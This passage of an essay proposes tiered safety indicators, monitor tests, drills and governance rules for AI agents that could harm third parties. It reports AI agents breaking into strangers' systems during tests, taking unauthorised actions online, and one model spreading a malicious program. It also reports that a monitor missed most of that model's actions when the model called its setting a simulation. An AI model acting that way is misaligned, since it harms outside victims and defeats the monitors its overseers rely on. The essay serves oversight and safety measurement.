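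Tier 1 could cover any death or injury, the loss of an essential service, or at least $100,000 of damage. It should also include cases where a stranger has to take an important system offline as a precaution, even if the agent turns out to have damaged nothing. Such a shutdown is equivalent to an order for people near a refinery to shelter. The thresholds should be no higher for strangers than for customers.

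The company should count events, sessions and victims separately. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its three incidents involved six test runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The count is therefore three events or six of 141,006 runs, depending on the unit. Neither count includes the fifteen systems that ran a malicious program from just one of the incidents.

Denominators can also mislead. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents in a UK AI Security Institute study took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

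The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, but they don't measure the same thing. The institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, while many of Anthropic's runs may have had none. An agent that can't reach a stranger's system can't damage it, so the denominator should count only sessions with network access. These should include tests, because the known break-ins happened during tests.

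### More danger or better detection?

The Tier 3 count depends on detecting the agent's action. OpenAI has built a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session if the agent seems to be getting around a limit. The user can continue the session if the alarm was false. This is a sensible way to protect the user's own files, but the user may have little reason to be careful when a stranger's system is at risk, so someone else should decide whether to continue in those cases.

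If a monitor stops more actions, the agents may be behaving worse or the monitor may have improved. Similarly, a rise in publicly recorded incidents may reflect more harm or better reporting. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that recorded AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates.

A company can separate the two explanations for its own agents by planting violations and seeing how many the monitor catches.

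| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Actions stopped | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Share of planted violations caught | 30% | 80% |
| Estimated attempts | 5,000 | 3,750 |

The number of stopped actions has doubled, but the estimated number of attempts has fallen by a quarter. A manager who saw only the number of stopped actions would wrongly conclude that attempts had risen, and might punish the team that improved the monitor.

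This correction works only if planted violations are about as hard to spot as real ones. Anthropic's monitor flagged very few of Mythos 5's actions when the model had described its surroundings as a simulation, so some planted violations should include similar misleading explanations. An outside evaluator should write at least some of the planted violations, because the monitor's designers may not think of the cases it misses.

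Tier 3 is also the most useful tier when models change every few months. At the sample rate, a new version that runs 200,000 sessions in its first week should produce about 30 stopped actions. If it produces 60 and the monitor hasn't changed, the new version is almost certainly worse. The same week should produce only 0.12 Tier 2 events, so a week without one doesn't show that the version is safe. UL 4600 requires companies to link each result to the version that produced it, and AI developers could easily do the same.

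### Are the safeguards ready?

High average monitoring coverage can hide a dangerous gap. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local set-ups. That is excellent coverage if every session is equally dangerous. But if one session in 1,000 is a hacking test, and each test is 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary session to harm a third party, about half of the danger is in 0.1% of the sessions. The sample set therefore has a separate figure for high-risk sessions, which could include hacking tests, sessions with a new model and sessions in which the agent holds passwords.

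Companies should count temporary exceptions separately. Hopkins suggests that drilling companies track how many safety devices staff have bypassed for more than a set period, such as 30 days. An AI company could do the same for teams and tools that are exempt from monitoring. Anthropic went eleven months without running its bioweapon filters on contractors' chats. A 30-day limit could have exposed that gap about ten months earlier if someone had recorded the exemption.

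An outside evaluator could run drills by starting a harmless agent that appears to attack a stranger's system and timing how long staff take to stop it. Speed matters because Mythos 5's malicious program reached other people's systems in less than an hour. The slowest response may be more informative than the median. For example, a company that usually responds in 25 minutes but once took 190 may have nobody on duty at weekends.

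People who want to misuse an agent also look for ways around its safeguards, a problem refineries rarely have with their relief valves. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an agent and its safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. If one of those ten publishes a method that works half the time and all 1,000 people try it the next day, about 500 will succeed. The 99% figure was correct only for the methods people were using when the company measured it.

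A developer should therefore keep testing with new attack methods and measure how many days it takes to block each one after it becomes public. Campos and colleagues also recommend indicators of conditions outside the company, such as growing use of AI by cybercriminals. By tracking these, the developer could see a likely rise in the number of attackers before its own figures get worse.

Good Tier 4 results can't prove that an agent is safe. Many AI safeguards are new, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that some have no sustained record of working in real conditions. An AI company may repair every monitor on time and still not know how often a working monitor misses an attack, whereas a refinery can use years of data on how often a type of valve fails.

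### Harms that nobody thought of

Choosing indicators requires a list of ways things can go wrong, and the list for AI is short and uncertain. Databases of past incidents aren't representative, and the worst events may have no precedent. The hazard in the table is one of the easier cases, because agents have already broken into strangers' systems and companies have described how it happened. It would be much harder to choose indicators for a slow loss of public trust in the news.

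Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that test the other indicators. One is the surprise rate, the share of serious losses that occurred without an earlier warning sign. In the sample year there were 13 events in Tiers 1 and 2. If Tiers 3 and 4 gave no warning of five of them, the surprise rate would be 38%, and the company should work out what it could have measured before each of the five. Another indicator shows whether alerts arrive faster than staff can investigate them.

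The break-ins of 2026 would score differently on this measure. OpenAI received several alarms before it understood what its agents were doing at Hugging Face, so its main problem was its response. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching old records, so they would count as surprises.

Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested these indicators. The surprise rate is also available only after someone has suffered a loss, which is far too late for an engineered pandemic. Stelling and colleagues note that irreversible or very large harms leave little opportunity to learn from experience. For these harms, developers need people to search for dangers that aren't on any list, and should be cautious about treating a search that finds nothing as evidence of safety.

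Indicators can also stop working when a company uses its agents for something new, as BP's leak counts did when BP applied them to drilling. Suppose the imaginary company starts using its agents to manage hospital appointments. An agent that cancels the wrong patients' operations has permission to cancel operations, so nothing would appear in Tier 3, and the agent hasn't broken into anything either. The company would have to add a Tier 2 event for wrongly cancelled care and a Tier 4 check on how often staff review cancellations.

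Some hazards may not yet be suited to numerical thresholds. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to set one. Many of the obstacles to making such a weapon are physical, but most tests measure only the information a model can provide.

### What the tiers still miss

Victims can report harm in Tiers 1 and 2 only if they have a way to reach the company. The complaints page may require a login, which excludes anyone without an account. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends simple channels for reporting incidents and near misses, and a routine for using the reports to improve tests and safeguards. These channels should be open to everyone, and the company should publish how many reports it receives from non-users, how quickly it replies and how many turn out to be correct.

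It also helps if AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, as a researcher named Ortega proposes (cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, 2025). Otherwise, staff who have just discovered an embarrassing break-in will have to decide whether it is serious enough to report.

A reporting channel will still miss many victims. According to The State of AI, two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the break-ins. Other victims may notice an attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. Companies could make their agents easier to identify, for example by attaching a code to each request an agent sends to a website, though an agent that has escaped its controls might not attach one. Companies therefore also have to search their own logs and contact any victims they find.

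The tiers also don't show how much risk each stranger faces. Suppose a company's agents harm 200 strangers in one year and 400 the next, while its users grow from one million to four million. In both years, the agents come into contact with systems that hold data on 50 million strangers.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers harmed | 200 | 400 |
| Per million users | 200 | 100 |
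| Per million strangers exposed | 4 | 8 |

Harm per user has halved, while the risk to each exposed stranger has doubled. The company can use the rate per user to see how much harm comes with each sale, which may help with planning. The rate per person exposed matters to strangers, because they don't become safer just because the company gains customers. Estimating how many people an agent might affect is difficult, so the company should also publish its method and the total number of people harmed.

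Finally, a count of past events can't include a disaster that hasn't happened, so the company also needs to estimate the expected harm to outsiders. This estimate must include harm beyond the value of the company's own assets, which is the most the company itself could lose. The table gives such an estimate for the imaginary company, which has assets of $5 billion.

| What might happen | How often | Harm each time | Expected harm a year | If capped at $5 billion |
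|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small break-in | 12 a year | $50,000 | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Serious failure at one organisation | Once a year | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Attack that spreads through hospitals and banks | Once in 2,000 years | $200 billion | $100 million | $2.5 million |
| Total | | | $104.6 million | $7.1 million |

The cap removes 93% of the expected harm, all of it from the rarest event. The probability of that event is largely a guess. If the probability were ten times higher, the event would add $1 billion a year instead of $100 million. If it were ten times lower, the event would add $10 million, still more than twice the expected harm from the other two rows combined. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can give a false sense of precision, so the company should report the whole range.

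### Using the numbers in decisions

An indicator makes little difference unless someone has to act on it. The table lists ways each indicator could affect the launch of a new agent, executives' pay and reports to the board.

| Measure | Launch | Pay | Board report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Pause until investigators find the cause | Executives lose their safety bonus, including recent years' | At once, with a full account |
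| Tier 2 | Delay if the new version is clearly worse | Reduce the bonus if staff hid an event | Every quarter, with the number of victims |
| Tier 3 | Compare versions before wider release | No effect | Every quarter, with the share of planted violations caught |
| Tier 4 | Must meet minimum levels | Largest part of the safety bonus | Every quarter, including the worst results |
| Reports from non-users | Resolve serious ones first | Reward prompt replies, not low numbers | Every quarter, with examples |
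| Harm per person exposed | Limit the release if it would rise too far | No effect | Every year, with the total harmed |
| Expected external harm | High estimate must be within the tolerance | No effect | Every year, as a range |

Companies should set launch rules before they see the results. Suppose the imaginary company had decided to launch an agent that can complete a full simulated attack only if monitors work on at least 99% of high-risk sessions and no drill takes longer than 30 minutes. Its figures are 97% and 190 minutes, so it would have to wait. Without a rule, managers under pressure to launch could easily decide that 97% was close enough.

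These rules should also cover tests and use by the company's own staff. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know very little about how they make that decision. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

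Linking pay to these indicators is harder. If staff earned a bonus for a low Tier 3 count, they could lower the count by making the monitor less sensitive. Tier 1 events are so rare that a yearly bonus for having none would mostly reward luck. It is safer to reward good Tier 4 results, as long as outside evaluators measure them, and to hold back part of the bonus for several years. An executive who left a weak safeguard to a successor could then still lose money when it failed.

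Campos and colleagues recommend that the executive in charge of the risk process should not help decide whether to take the risks. Internal auditors should report to a committee of the board, because managers at every level have a reason to share good news and withhold bad news.

Board reports should also show harm to users and harm to third parties separately. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established practice of accepting an increase in one risk if another falls by at least as much. Suppose an update would reduce the expected harm to users by $30 million a year and raise the expected harm to third parties by $20 million. A board that saw only the $10 million fall in total harm would probably approve the update. With separate figures, the directors would at least know that they were asking third parties to bear more risk to benefit users.
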